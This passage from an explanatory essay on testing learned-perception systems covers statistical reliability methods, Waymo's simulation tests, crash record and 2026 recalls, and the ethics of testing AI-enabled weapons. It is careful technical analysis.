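Suppose the second kind happens only when the sun is low and the road is wet, and that the car fails in 2% of such runs. The tester assumed that the sun is low in 10% of driving and the road is wet in 2%, then multiplied the two as if they were independent to get 0.2%. This gives the second kind its probability of 4 in 100,000. But wet roads and low sun are both common on winter afternoons. If they coincide in 1% of driving, the second kind has a probability of 20 in 100,000, and the total is 21 in 100,000. The estimate is about four times too low, even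 though the tester's figures for low sun and wet roads were both right.

More runs would eventually have corrected the answer in the case of the missed region. Here, a million more runs would only bring the estimate closer to 5 in 100,000, which is wrong. Correcting it requires measuring how often the conditions occur, using weather records and traffic counts.

The tester can at least show how much the answer depends on the doubtful figure. If r is the share of driving with both low sun and a wet road, the failure probability is

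0.00001 + 0.02 · r

This gives 3 in 100,000 if r is 0.1% and 21 in 100,000 if r is 1%. The tester can calculate such a range by reweighting the completed runs, but only for conditions that those runs included. No run in Norden and colleagues' OpenPilot test started with a stopped car, so reweighting could not have covered that case.

### Failed refutations

Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but no number of white swans can prove it. Falsification in engineering has the same asymmetry, since one crash disproves the claim that the simulated car never crashes, but no number of safe runs can prove it. Popper called a theory "corroborated" if it had survived serious attempts to refute it. He insisted that the term describes only past tests, and that passing them doesn't make the theory probable or guarantee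 anything about the future.

That is awkward for an engineer, who has to decide whether to put the car on the road. But Popper thought a theory earns credit for surviving an attempted refutation only if it could easily have failed the test.

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, made this idea more precise in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996). She argued that passing a test supports a claim only if the test would very probably have exposed the claim if it were false. For example, someone who checks one pocket for lost keys and doesn't find them learns almost nothing about whether they are in the house.

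Random sampling meets Mayo's condition, and a tester can calculate how well. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 independent runs from the base distribution have at least a 95% chance of producing a failure if the failure rate is above 1 in 1,000, so finding none is good evidence that the rate is lower. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) similarly interpret classical confidence as a measure of how strongly a test challenges an unreliable system.

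The corresponding figure for a search is the detection rate d, the probability that the search would have found a failure of a given kind if the system had one. This rate is usually unknown. In the example with two kinds of failure, d was practically 100% for the first and 0.1% for the second, so the same thousand runs tested thoroughly for the first kind but hardly at all for the second.

Bayes' theorem shows how much depends on d. If h is the probability, before the search, that the system has such a failure, the probability after a clean search is

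h(1 − d) / (h(1 − d) + 1 − h)

| Detection rate | Chance of a failure after a clean search, if 50% before | The same, if 99% before |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 99% |
| 50% | 33% | 98% |
| 95% | 5% | 83% |

The last column is the basis of a common objection to Mayo. If nearly every new perception system has a failure of this kind, a system that has just passed a search with a 95% detection rate probably has one too, even though the search seems severe. Mayo answers that a figure like 83% describes the group of systems that this one came from, not how well this one has been tested. A regulator deciding whether to approve the car needs to know both, and both require an estimate of d.

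Repeating the search doesn't necessarily help. If each search had an independent 50% chance of finding the failure, five would find it 97% of the time. But if the search always finds the same half of the possible kinds of failure and never the rest, the fifth clean result adds nothing to the first. If Fremont and colleagues had run all their tests with X-Plane's shadows switched off, they would not have found TaxiNet's trouble with the aircraft's shadow, however many tests they ran.

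### Planting faults to measure detection

The direct way to measure d is to plant known faults and count how many the search finds. Harlan Mills of IBM proposed this for ordinary software in the early 1970s. Suppose a tester plants 20 faults and the search finds 15 of them, along with six real ones. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the six are about three quarters of all the real faults, so about two have not been found.

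When the search finds no real faults, this formula always gives an estimate of zero remaining, even if the search found only one of the 20 planted faults. The planted faults can then only be used to measure the detection rate. If the search finds all 20, the rate is at least 86% with 95% confidence. To show that the rate is at least 95% with the same confidence, the search would have to find 59 planted faults and miss none.

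A tester could plant a fault in a perception system by deleting the detector's output under chosen conditions, such as whenever a vehicle is orange or the sun is within ten degrees of the horizon. The coverage figures that Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues report for the lunar lander are a kind of detection rate, and the 3% for adaptive stress testing is very poor.

The weak point is the assumption that planted faults resemble real ones. People choose both the faults to plant and the conditions for the search to vary from those they can think of, so a search will tend to find the planted faults and may still miss one like TaxiNet's shadow. It is better to plant real faults that developers have already found and repaired. Uber could have put back the code that discarded an object's past positions whenever its label changed, then checked whether its simulated tests exposed the problem.

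Seeding, or planting known faults, helps answer the objection that failures may lie between the tested points, because it shows how often the search misses them. It also helps when the software is updated, because a tester can plant the same faults in each new version and measure again. It doesn't measure how often the conditions that cause failures occur in use.

### Counting the failures that are still new

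Another approach borrows from how biologists estimate the number of undiscovered species. If an expedition is still finding new beetle species every day, there are probably many more to find. *STADS* (2018), by Marcel Böhme, applies this idea to fuzzing, which tests software by running it on large numbers of generated inputs. A "species" might be a path through the software's code or a type of error.

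The estimate comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once in n tests, the chance that the next test reveals a new species is about

f₁ / n

Suppose 10,000 random drives produce 12 kinds of failure, three of which occur only once. The chance that the next drive reveals a new kind is about 3 in 10,000. Testers can estimate by extrapolation how much a longer test would reduce that chance.

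According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), which sets out the same approach, the formula gives an upper bound on the chance of hitting an error even when no test has found one. An error would be a new species, so the chance of hitting one can't exceed the chance of hitting any new species. However, the 3/n rule often gives a tighter bound. If 100,000 independent tests show no error but 50 harmless behaviours have appeared once each, the species estimate is 50 in 100,000, while the 3/n rule gives 3 in 100,000. The species method is more useful for estimating how many other kinds of failure remain once testing has found some.

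The estimate describes the distribution that the tests came from. In the example with two kinds of failure, a thousand runs find the first kind about a hundred times and no kind exactly once, so the estimated chance of a new kind is zero. That is nearly right for the tests, since the true chance under the proposal is 1 in a million, but the chance in real use is 40 times higher. If a search changes its proposal as it goes, its runs don't all come from one distribution, which complicates the estimate further.

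Failures of learned perception also don't fall into natural species. An ordinary program takes different paths through its code, but a typical neural network performs much the same calculation on every image, so someone has to decide which failures belong together. Norden and colleagues sorted OpenPilot's crashes into four groups by weather and speed. A finer sorting would have produced more groups with a single member, which would have raised the estimate of what was left to find. The method therefore only partly answers the objection about gaps, and the count has to start again after an update.

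### Adding prior evidence to clean miles

Conservative Bayesian inference deals with the rarity of failures by combining test miles with what engineers already know. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Nobody has evidence for that much detail, so some of it has to be assumed, and when a test contains no failures, those assumptions can determine the result.

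Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, a group that includes Strigini, ask the assessor for much less. The assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some engineering goal ε. Many different priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable conclusion. For a clean record of n miles, the confidence that the rate is at most p is then

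θ(1 − ε)^n / (θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n)

The formula puts all the assessor's belief at ε, the highest rate that belief allows, and all the doubt just above p, where an unacceptable car is hardest to tell from an acceptable one.

Zhao and colleagues applied this to Kalra and Paddock's question of how many miles a car must drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as a human driver. The engineering goal was a car 100 times safer than a human driver.

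| Confidence in the goal before road testing | Miles without a death | Time for 100 cars at 25 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million | 3 years |
| 10% | 476 million | 22 years |
| Kalra and Paddock's method, no prior | 275 million | 12.5 years |

The first row requires fewer miles because the assessor starts out confident. Driving 69 million miles raises that confidence only from 90% to 95%, so most of it was assumed before the test began, a problem Littlewood and Strigini had warned about in 1993. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to justify such strong prior beliefs. Their best suggestion is a simple safety system that can stop the car without machine learning and that engineers could verify by traditional means. But if that system gets its list of obstacles from the learned detector, it will miss any pedestrian the detector misses.

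One death during testing greatly increases the mileage this method requires. Even with 90% prior confidence, it then takes 3.9 billion miles to support a limit of about four deaths per billion miles. A prior that treats all rates as equally likely would require only 1.15 billion.

Zhao and colleagues say that simulation could supply some of the prior confidence, and a clean search is one way to do this. Testers can plant faults to measure the search's detection rate, use Bayes' theorem to turn that rate into a confidence, and then add the evidence from road miles. But the goal in the table is about one death in 9 billion miles. A clean search with a 95% detection rate for planted faults provides little evidence about a death rate that low unless the simulator and the base distribution are both very accurate.

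The records also need enough detail to distinguish types of failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm. It shows that if the log records only that a failure occurred, without its type, even a deliberately cautious analysis can be dangerously optimistic.

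### Carrying evidence into new conditions and new software

The same approach can transfer part of a clean record to different conditions. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven through a winter without failure and will now drive through a summer in the same city. It describes each season as a probability distribution over traffic situations. In the numerical example, the assessor is 80% confident that the failure probability in each season is below 1 in 10,000 per situation, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter.

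After 200 summer situations without a failure, the assessor can be at least 84.4% confident that the summer failure probability is below 1 in 1,000. Adding 1,000 winter situations without a failure raises this to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more such summer situations would. Further winter situations add less and less, because they can't remove the doubt about whether summer is no worse than winter.

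This partly answers the objection about unknown conditions of use. It covers a change from one set of conditions to another, provided someone can compare the two. In the example, the 90% depends on the share of dangerous situations falling from 14% to 9% because of less rain and better light. That reasoning is risky for learned perception, because people may not recognize which situations are dangerous. For example, few people would have counted a sunny afternoon as dangerous for TaxiNet.

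Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work, but Zhao and colleagues had already extended the method to new versions in 2020. The assessor again needs some confidence that the update has not made the system worse. There is little reason to assume this of a retrained network. Fremont and colleagues found that retraining TaxiNet with extra images of the runway crossing made it worse overall.

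## Waymo's simulated tests, crash record and 2026 recalls

Fremont and colleagues could retrain TaxiNet and make it worse without endangering anyone. Waymo changes software that is already carrying passengers. It has published some of the tests it uses to look for failures, and US rules oblige it to report crashes and safety defects. In 2026 it filed recalls over flooded roads, freeway construction zones and closed freeway lanes, so outsiders can compare the failures Waymo looked for with some that happened. (Nobody takes a robotaxi back to a dealer in such a recall. Waymo owns the cars and changes their software or the places they may drive.)

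### Replaying fatal crashes

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, began with the fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. They left out crashes in conditions that Waymo's cars were not meant to handle, reconstructed the remaining 72, and simulated them with Waymo's software driving one of the vehicles. The software replaced either the initiator, the road user whose action began the crash, or the responder, who had to react.

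| Role of Waymo's software | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In the three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the simulated Waymo from behind.

The perfect score for initiators is less impressive than it looks, because many fatal crashes begin with a driver who is drunk, speeding or running a red light. Software that obeys the law avoids those crashes without any difficult perception or planning. The responder's role is harder because the other driver still makes the mistake.

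The method can't find every kind of failure, because a collection of human crashes, however large, gives no probability to crashes that only software would cause. This breaks Sarkar and Czarnecki's condition for a proposal distribution. For example, software may lose the record of which way a pedestrian was walking when it reclassifies her as a bicycle, an error a human driver wouldn't make. No lidar recorded the Chandler crashes, so the reconstructions could supply the vehicles' positions and speeds but no original sensor data on which a detector might fail.

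### An attentive driver as the yardstick

Some crashes are unavoidable, so a simulated collision doesn't always mean that the software did badly. Waymo's researchers therefore built a model of a good human driver, called NIEON (non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict), to compare the software with. The modelled driver is never drunk, tired or looking at a phone, but its reaction time still depends on how quickly the situation departs from what a driver would expect. It then brakes or steers as people do.

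*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano et al., 2022) describes the company's main test, which covers conflicts that another road user starts and that require urgent braking or steering. Waymo takes these conflicts from records of human crashes and from its own test driving, and its engineers add others that they expect in a given operating domain. Waymo builds the simulations from sensor data that is either simulated or recorded on a test track or public roads. For each group of conflicts, it compares the software's collisions and expected serious injuries with those of a modelled driver.

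In a companion paper, also from 2022, Scanlon and colleagues compared Waymo's software with the same modelled driver in 16 reconstructed fatal crashes. The modelled driver avoided 10 of them (62.5%) and the software avoided 12 (75%). The estimated risk of serious injury fell by 84% with the modelled driver and by 93% with the software. A difference of two crashes in 16 could easily be chance, but the modelled driver never looks away, so matching it is already a demanding standard.

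Comparisons between Waymo's software and a modelled human driver depend on where the simulated conflict begins. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. Waymo said that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that according to its model an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. A car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph, so this result favours the software. But the modelled driver starts at the Waymo's speed. A careful person might have been driving more slowly beside a school, and a test of reactions doesn't measure that difference. Federal investigators opened inquiries into the crash.

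Kusano and colleagues wrote that Waymo's collection of conflicts converges on a representative set for each operating domain, helped by more than ten years of road testing. This resembles the species argument, in which an expedition that stops finding new beetle species has probably found most of them. But the collection contains conflicts that other people start, and none of the 2026 recalls fits easily into a test of responses to other drivers' mistakes. A car that drives into a closed lane, for example, has made the mistake itself.

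Outsiders can't rerun any of these tests, because neither the software nor the full set of scenarios is public. Waymo's researchers wrote the scenarios, built the model driver and scored the results.

### A simulator that generates its own sensor data

In February 2026 Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, a neural network that generates driving scenes. Waymo's engineers adapted it from Genie 3, a general Google DeepMind model that was trained on a very large collection of videos and generates interactive environments. They trained it further to produce lidar data to go with the camera images, in the format of Waymo's own sensors.

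Engineers can control a scene in three ways. They can change how the Waymo drives, for example to test whether it could safely have proceeded in a recorded situation where it gave way. They can rearrange the road, the traffic lights and the other road users. Or they can describe a change in words, such as snow or dusk, or request an entirely invented scene. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam video into a simulation with camera and lidar data, and a version that uses less computing power runs longer scenes.

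Waymo's simulator produces new sensor data as the car moves, so in principle a test can run from raw images to steering and include learned perception throughout. Several earlier tests could not do this. The Michigan group gave Autoware the true position of every object, and recorded scans don't change when the simulated car turns. An older way of rebuilding a recorded scene breaks down when the simulated car strays far from the original route, and Waymo says its new model is more robust to this.

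The announcement shows a tornado, a fire, an elephant, a lion, a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex and a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with floating furniture. It omits how many scenes Waymo tested, how many the software failed and how engineers choose the scenes. The description could fit either a search guided by robustness values or a person typing ideas into a prompt, and the search would be much more thorough.

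The announcement also includes no measurements of the simulation-to-reality gap. Realistic-looking images don't prove that the gap is small, since a detector can respond to details people don't notice. A convincing test would recreate drives Waymo has already recorded, run the detector on both the real and generated sensor data, and compare its mistakes.

Finally, the scenes come without probabilities. Genie 3 learned from videos, which show tornadoes far more often than drivers encounter them. The World Model can help show that a failure is possible, but to estimate how often it will happen, Waymo would need a base distribution from another source. Nothing in the announcement suggests that it has added one. Waymo reports billions of simulated miles, but nobody can convert them into a failure rate without knowing how it chose them.

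### The crash record

Waymo's strongest evidence comes from driving on public roads. Its software had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver by February 2026. In the autumn the company was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) both give this figure, and Potter adds an 82% reduction in crashes that cause injury. Neither article gives the mileage or the confidence intervals behind these figures.

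Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, using data through the end of January 2025. They took Waymo's crashes from the reports that companies must send to the federal regulator, and calculated human crash rates from police reports and state mileage figures for similar vehicles and roads in the same places.

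| Crashes compared | Reduction against human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections, any injury | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| Between vehicles at intersections, airbag deployed | 91% | 76% to 98% |
| All types, serious injury or worse | 85% | 39% to 99% |

Injuries to pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly less common than with human drivers, and none of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common. The estimate for serious injuries, in the last row of the table, is much less certain than the others because such injuries are rare and it must rest on only a handful of events. Its interval runs from a modest improvement to the near-elimination of such crashes.

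Critics object that the researchers work for Waymo, which also supplied the mileage, and that the human average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars without automatic braking, so beating it is easier than beating a sober driver in a new car. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024) partly addressed the second objection in a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re. They compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles and found 92% fewer injury claims than among human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than among people driving recent models. That comparison rested on two injury claims against Waymo. A robotaxi also has no driver to injure and often travels empty, which lowers injury counts without making crashes less frequent. This affects the airbag figures less.

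Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long argued that robotaxi companies have driven too few miles to make claims about deaths. The arithmetic still supported him in February 2026. At the 2013 national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about two deaths in 200 million miles. A fleet with the same death rate would have about an 11% chance of driving that far without a death, so even a record with no deaths would fall short of the usual standard of proof. Waymo's fleet is growing, and the additional miles will settle this objection sooner than the others.

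Even so, the difference in injury crashes is too large and consistent for these objections to account for it. On the city streets where Waymo collected the data, its cars were very probably involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

The crash record doesn't show how much Waymo's failure-seeking tests contribute to its safety, because it measures the whole service, including expensive sensors, detailed maps, remote staff who can advise cars in confusing situations, and managers who keep cars off the road in bad weather. Automated driving also avoids crashes caused by drivers who drink or text, so the record would be good even if Waymo had never simulated rare events. Measuring the effect of the tests would require a second fleet developed the same way but without them, and no company will put one on the road. A smaller study might record which dangerous faults each kind of test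 caught before release, but Waymo has not published such a list.

The 2025 figures also have little bearing on freeways, because Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, after the data ended. Two of the three main recalls of 2026 concerned freeways.

### A flooded road

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit, where the water was too deep to drive through. The car detected water that might be impassable and slowed down but kept going, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Like all such reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), it contains the company's own account. Four days after the incident, Waymo decided to recall all 3,791 of its vehicles that could drive without a human at the wheel.

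In this case, perception detected the flooding at least well enough to trigger a response. The fault was in planning, because on faster roads the software might slow for a flooded lane without stopping. In its account, the company doesn't explain why higher speed made the difference. One possible reason is that stopping on a fast road risks a rear-end collision, so the designers may have made the software less likely to stop there. Uber's engineers made a similar trade-off when they delayed emergency braking to avoid false alarms.

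Waymo's February announcement showed a flood, but it was standing water in a cul-de-sac, and the April failure required a faster road. A single striking scene would not have revealed that failure, but a search that varied both water depth and speed limit might have.

The choice of safety requirement could matter as much as the choice of scene. The car in April would have met a requirement to "detect floodwater and slow down". But if the robustness value were the distance between the stopped car and the edge of the water, the same run would have scored below zero. Nobody outside Waymo knows which requirement, if any, the company applied to its simulated floods.

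On the day of the incident, Waymo began using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. NHTSA recorded this as an interim remedy and required an amended report describing the final one. The restriction is sensible, but it depends on anticipating the flood, so it would not help with a burst water main in dry weather. Simulated floods could not test the interim remedy because it narrowed the operating domain without changing how the car behaves when it meets deep water. A suitable test would use old weather records to check how many real floods the restrictions would have anticipated.

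### Closed ramps and cones

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events that spring in which Waymo cars entered construction zones. In Phoenix, one car on April 11 and five on April 19 drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put in place what it called operational mitigations, including better awareness of closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered active construction.

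At least one of the spring incidents frightened the people inside the car. A passenger said it drove through cones, swerved around huge trucks and sped away from police (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*).

In the recall report, Waymo says that the software gave too much weight to avoiding other dangers on the freeway "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. These are different faults. If the network didn't recognise the cones as a closure, perception failed, and engineers might need new training images. If it recognised them but the software steered into the closed lane to avoid something else, such as a slow truck, planning failed and more images of cones would not help. Waymo is clearer about the Phoenix events, where it says the cars did not recognise the ramp signs. Maps and operations also failed there, because the work was planned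 and someone could have entered the closure in the car's map before the car arrived.

Engineers could separate the two faults with the substitution that Fremont and colleagues used on TaxiNet. They would replay each incident in simulation and give the planner the true cone positions and extent of the closure. If the simulated car then stayed out of the closed area, the fault was in perception. Waymo may well have done this, since its internal committee kept cars off the freeways until it could identify the root causes, but the report includes no results, and the box for describing the cause is empty.

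The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority over other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one, so the update addressed both possible faults. Installation ran from June 16 to June 29. Freeway driving resumed in some places on June 25, but not on Bay Area freeways until around the beginning of August.

The 13 events fell on three dates, so it would be wrong to treat them as independent failures. Every car runs much the same software, so a closure that confuses one car is likely to confuse the next, whereas human drivers' mistakes are more varied. When seven cars make the same error at a roadworks on the same day, the workers there are put in danger seven times.

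### Eight more incidents, then three

The June repair did not prevent further closed-lane incidents. The November recall documents, which Rivers summarises, list eight between October 1 and November 6. According to the recall report, quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, Waymo changed its software on November 6 to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". The documents also list three incidents on November 9, when three cars entered freeway lanes that crews had closed with cones.

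| Repair | What Waymo changed | Next known closed-lane incidents |
|---|---|---|
| After April 19 | Temporary freeway restrictions, then operational measures to improve awareness of closures | May 18: seven cars |
| June 16 to 29 | Software to recognise construction zones, give them priority and slow down | October 1 to November 6: eight incidents |
| November 6 | Software to reduce exposure to closed lanes | November 9: three cars |
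| Mid-November | No driverless freeway trips while Waymo develops a remedy | None possible on freeways |

Press accounts disagree about some of the dates. Potter reports that three Waymos entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on November 5, and that another tried to pass police on Interstate 280 the next day. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, wrote on November 17 that the police incident had happened the week before, which rules out November 6. Rivers also puts the two events a day apart. November 9 and 10 would fit the recall report and everything else except Potter's dates. The date of the closure matters because November 5 was before the update and November 9 was after it.

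The November fault again seems to involve both perception and planning, since Wilkins quotes a description of it as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid closed lane[s]". Wilkins attributes the phrase to California's regulator but links it to the federal recall report. "Reduce exposure" could also mean routing cars away from known closures, which is closer to mapping and would not help a car handle a closure missing from its map.

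By October Waymo had 13 recorded examples of closed lanes on which to base simulated tests. An obvious way to test the June repair would be to vary each incident by changing the gap between cones, knocking one over, moving the work lights, adding a truck alongside and repeating the approach at dusk. The World Model's controls for layout, weather and time of day seem ideal for this. Waymo has not published any such tests of the repair. The autumn incidents suggest that the company either missed some variants or tested them in simulation, where the cars did better than they did on the road.

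The June software may still have been a partial success. There were 13 events spanning 38 days in the spring and 11 spanning 40 days in the autumn, so if Waymo's cars drove many more freeway miles in the autumn, incidents per mile fell. Waymo has not said how many freeway miles its cars drove in either period or how many closures they passed without trouble, so we can't tell whether the software helped. The November 9 incidents are similarly ambiguous. If all three cars entered the same closure, the update left at least one dangerous situation unfixed, but this is little evidence of whether it made such situations rarer.

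### Police, school buses and narrow repairs

The Interstate 280 incident instead involved a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them to slow or clear a freeway. The Waymo tried to overtake and moved briefly onto the shoulder before an officer blocked it. The June software had improved the car's response to emergency vehicles but, according to the recall report, only "when the AV detects that it may be in a construction zone". A traffic break on an open freeway may have fallen outside that condition. A fix that covers only the circumstances of the original fault can pass a replay of that incident and still fail in similar situations.

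Waymo filed a second recall on the same day as the one for closed lanes. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The Waymo followed the officer's directions until something temporarily hid the officer from view. The summary of the recall in Rivers's article describes cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. These accounts suggest that the software dropped the instruction when the officer was hidden. If so, the fault resembles the discarded track in Tempe. Testing for it would take a scene in which a van passes between the car and the officer, with the timing varied by fractions of a second. An adaptive stress test is well suited to finding the timing that causes the failure. Waymo finished updating the cars on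 November 6, before it filed the recall. These accounts don't describe how it tested the update.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records that Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. All the affected cars had the new software by then. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering nearly 3,000 vehicles, into whether that fix had failed. According to Claims Journal, most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

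Tornadoes are rare, but a city fleet meets school buses, police officers and cones every day, and any tester would put them on a list of test conditions. The lists seem to have lacked combinations, such as an officer and a passing van or a flooded lane and a 40 mph limit. Littlewood and Strigini had made the same observation about ordinary software.

None of the recall documents attributes a failure to a wrong prediction of another road user's movements. This may be because Waymo is strong at prediction, the stage that its published tests concentrate on and that Delecki and colleagues stress-tested with simulated rain. Prediction errors may also be less likely to lead to recalls, because a misjudged pedestrian tends to look like a single accident, while a line of cars driving through cones looks like a defect.

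### California's freeway ban

On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's permit, barring its driverless cars from the state's freeways. The order became public on November 17. Kelety (2026), in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, reported that the department called the cars an "imminent hazard" and said they had repeatedly entered active work zones. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide, which affected five of its operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Waymo's recall over closed lanes followed on November 19 and covered 4,488 vehicles.

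Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, so they add nothing to its crash statistics. A fleet can cut serious crashes by 95% on average and still drive repeatedly into roadworks, so the company's figures can be accurate and the regulator's alarm justified. Eleven incidents without a collision are weak evidence that such incidents are harmless. Even if they were independent, the chance of a collision in each could be as high as 24%, at 95% confidence, and the three on November 9 were probably not independent.

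The department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before they return. Potter reports no pass mark or timetable. Showing with 95% confidence that the software handles 99% of closures would take about 300 without an error. These would have to be different closures, since 300 cars passing the same cones would be closer to a single trial. Waymo could collect some of that evidence on freeways, where it is still testing with trained staff at the wheel. Simulation could supply many more closures if Waymo first showed that the simulator reproduces past incidents. A good start would be to run the software from before November 6 through a generated copy of the November 9 closure, because the software should fail there if the simulator is faithful. At the end of November 2026 the company was still working on the remedy.

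## Testing weapons that rely on learned perception

A weapon's target recognition has to work against people who are trying to fool it, whereas a road crew that closes a freeway lane isn't trying to fool a Waymo. Mistakes in target recognition can also kill people whom the laws of war protect. A state can't check a neural network by reading its parameters, so it relies heavily on tests. Can test results justify using a weapon whose target recognition nobody can explain?

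### Accuracy or explanations

The argument for relying on tests is that soldiers can't fully explain how they recognise a tank, just as engineers can't fully explain how a network does, and armies judge soldiers largely by how often they are right. By this reasoning, if a network would attack fewer civilians than a soldier with the same camera, a state that rejected it for being opaque would be choosing more civilian deaths.

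The counterargument is that a test score holds only for the conditions of the test, whereas an explanation can show where the score stops applying. The Berkeley researchers' detector missed traffic cones in front of an orange vehicle. Someone who knows that colour is the problem can predict trouble on a road full of orange lorries, which they couldn't do from the detector's average accuracy alone.

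Kwik and van Engers (2023), in *Performance or Explainability?*, take a position between these two. They conclude that the law of armed conflict requires a minimum of both performance and explainability, and that performance takes priority once a weapon meets both minimums. Suppose detector A classifies 97% of vehicles correctly and its explanations just meet the minimum, while detector B classifies 94% correctly and has much better explanations. Under this rule, a state should choose A. If A's explanations fell below the minimum, no level of accuracy would make up for it.

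The rule works only if the performance figure holds in war, and the 97% was measured on a test set. If enemy camouflage cut A's accuracy to 70% and B's to 90%, testers following the rule would have chosen the worse weapon. With better explanations, they might have anticipated this. Explainability should therefore be more than a tie-breaker when testers can't reproduce the conditions of use.

Davidovic and Regan (2023), in *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, think a state may develop such weapons to protect its population, but must first test them rigorously and review whether they can comply with international law. They want testing to continue throughout a weapon's life, with some tests repeated for each new environment. Where the risks are especially high, they prefer data from actual conditions to simulated data. They also recommend introducing a weapon's functions gradually,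 beginning with those that need the least evidence.

Davidovic and Regan also want testers to compare the network with a human or whatever else could do the same job. This is the right comparison for the argument about soldiers, but it requires error rates for both under the same conditions.

Testing also takes time, and a state that fears falling behind may skip it. Davidovic and Regan therefore add a second duty, which is to avoid frightening rivals into deploying untested weapons. They suggest that states publish how they test, without giving away technical details, and stop advertising AI as a decisive advantage.

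### What military testers say

Engineers who test conventional weapons often use the statistical design of experiments. With 20 factors, such as range, rain and target speed, each set high or low, there are about a million combinations. If the factors' effects simply add up, 24 well-chosen runs are enough to estimate all 20 effects.

Sparrow, Tate and colleagues wrote *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (2018) for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the US government. They argued that this approach can't guarantee adequate coverage of advanced autonomous systems, because there are too many possible situations and the systems' responses are too irregular. TaxiNet's response to cloud, for example, depended on the time of day, so cloud had no single effect for an experiment to estimate.

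Testers probably won't know the right distribution to sample from, "even in the absence of an adversary", so random sampling doesn't solve the problem. Sparrow and colleagues thought searching efficiently for problem areas was one key to testing these systems, but warned that it might not be enough.

They also concluded that black-box tests and mission results can't verify that a system's decisions are dependable. Testers need to record what the system perceived, what it inferred and which action it chose. Like Fremont and colleagues' test of TaxiNet with true positions, these records can show which stage failed even if the network remains opaque. Such records are harder to get from a single network that turns images directly into actions.

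Knowing which stage failed doesn't always lead to a repair. Sparrow and colleagues give the example of using Doppler radar, which detects motion, to find ground targets. If the radar misses fast vehicles, something is broken and engineers can fix it. If it misses slow ones, they can lower the detection threshold, but wind and clutter will then cause more false alarms. A stationary target may look exactly like its background to the radar, and then no design will work. Engineers can distinguish these cases because they understand the physics of radar, but for many autonomous systems, no theory predicts which problems are easy and which are hard.

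Machines with the same design and training are also likely to fail together, as Waymo's cars did at roadworks. An enemy who finds a shared fault can trigger it across an entire force.

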